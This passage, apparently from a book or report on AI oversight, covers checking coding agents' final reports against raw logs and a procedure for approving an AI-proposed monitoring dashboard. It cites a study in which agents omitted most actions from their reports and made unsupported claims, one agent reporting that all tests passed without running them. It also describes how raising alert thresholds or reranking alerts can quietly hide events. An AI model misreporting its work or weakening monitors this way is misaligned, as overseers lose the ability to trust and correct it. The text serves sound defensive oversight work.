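Planted faults test whether people notice what a display contains, but not whether its summaries are accurate. To check accuracy, a person has to compare the summaries with the raw record. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) made this comparison for 5,115 sessions in which developers used coding agents. On average, an agent's final report mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Unsupported claims were more worrying. One agent reported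 that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them.

People should do at least some of these comparisons themselves, because a model may accept claims that the log doesn't support. The researchers used a model to judge claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, then checked 99 of the verdicts by hand. The model found support in the log for 67% of those claims, and the human reader for 36%. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the reader judged unsupported. It was a Claude model, and about 83% of all the sessions came from Claude Code, so this may be another case of leniency towards a related system, although the study didn't test that explanation.

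Checkers can find unsupported claims by picking claims from the summaries and looking for the matching actions in the raw record. They can find omissions, such as the 2:14 a.m. access change, by picking actions from the record and looking for them on the display. Before reading the summary, the checker should decide whether an action deserved a mention, because a reassuring sentence could influence that decision.

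If a share q of items is faulty, a random sample of n contains at least one faulty item with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of items that are faulty | Chance that a sample of 300 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |

Random checks therefore find frequent problems easily but often miss rare ones. If a template softens the wording in a tenth of summaries, a morning of checking will reveal it, and a sample of 300 will estimate how common it is to within about three percentage points. If one action in 1,000 is faulty, a 95% chance of sampling a faulty one requires checking 2,995 actions, which takes 50 hours at a minute each. The checker must also recognise the fault. A checker who recognises 60% of faults would have a 16% chance of finding one in a sample of 300, and would need to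 check about 5,000 actions for a 95% chance.

For rare and serious events, fixed rules that examine every entry are a better choice. A company can also target its manual checks, and sessions that depart from an approved plan are a sensible place to start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further agents strayed from their stated plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the work, although the measure is coarse because most reports make so few claims.

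### Limits on alerts and changes

A display that passes its tests can still fail if it sends more alerts than people can handle. If an overseer has three hours a day for alerts and each takes 12 minutes to handle properly, the limit is 15 alerts a day.

A designer can meet such a limit by improving the monitor, but also by raising the alert threshold or combining several alerts into one. The company should therefore also set a minimum detection rate for planted faults. When alerts exceed the limit, a person should decide whether to add staff, slow the agents or accept more risk, because otherwise the software will drop the excess alerts without anyone having made that choice.

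People should also approve changes to thresholds and layouts. Ghanem reserves several decisions for people, including widening the range of actions a machine may take alone, disabling a safeguard and replacing a model. But Ghanem would let software rank alerts without approval, because ranking takes no action on the protected systems, and would audit the ranking for drift. That is too permissive for an oversight interface. If the overseer has time for only 15 alerts, moving one from tenth place to fortieth hides it just as raising the threshold above it would.

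Approvers need to see what a change would remove. Suppose an agent proposes raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 and describes this as "40% less noise". The company can run last month's logs through both versions and list every alert that would disappear. The access change, which scored 0.6, would be on that list.

Small changes can add up without any of them looking harmful. Five changes that each lower the detection rate by three percentage points would take it from 60% to 45%, but detecting just the first drop, from 60% to 57%, takes about 4,200 planted faults per display. Approvers should compare each new version with the last one that passed a full trial, as well as with the previous version.

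### A procedure for accepting an AI-proposed dashboard

The engineer's company could put these tests together as follows.

1. Before the agent proposes anything, the security team lists the events that overseers must learn about, how soon they must learn of them and what counts as a correct response. It also sets the alert limit and the lowest acceptable detection rate.
2. The agent submits the dashboard as fixed code, with a list of its rules for selecting, ordering, grouping and wording events. It has no access to the planted faults.
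3. Somebody outside the agent's team answers the five questions about independence. They also confirm that the events on the security team's list come straight from the server's log, in the server's own words.
4. The company runs past logs through the old and new dashboards, and reviewers examine every event that would disappear or move off the first screen.
5. Overseers use both dashboards in a trial with at least 173 planted faults for each. The company scores faults found, correct responses, needless interventions and time. If it tested several proposals, it repeats the trial for the winner with new faults.
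6. A named person who doesn't answer for the agent's results approves the dashboard or rejects it, and records why. The old version stays available.
7. After launch, the company continues to plant faults and to compare random summaries with the raw record. Any change to a threshold or layout goes back to step 4, and the old dashboard returns if detection falls below the minimum.

The weakest point is the choice of faults. People can plant only the kinds they have thought of, and a dashboard could display all of those well while hiding a kind nobody imagined. Ghanem suggests a partial test, dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the builder's own faults by their miss rate on faults from elsewhere. If overseers using the new dashboard miss 60% of the agent's real faults but 40% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the trial made the dashboard look better than it is. But the company needs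 a collection of the agent's real faults to calculate this ratio, and that collection can't include faults nobody has found.
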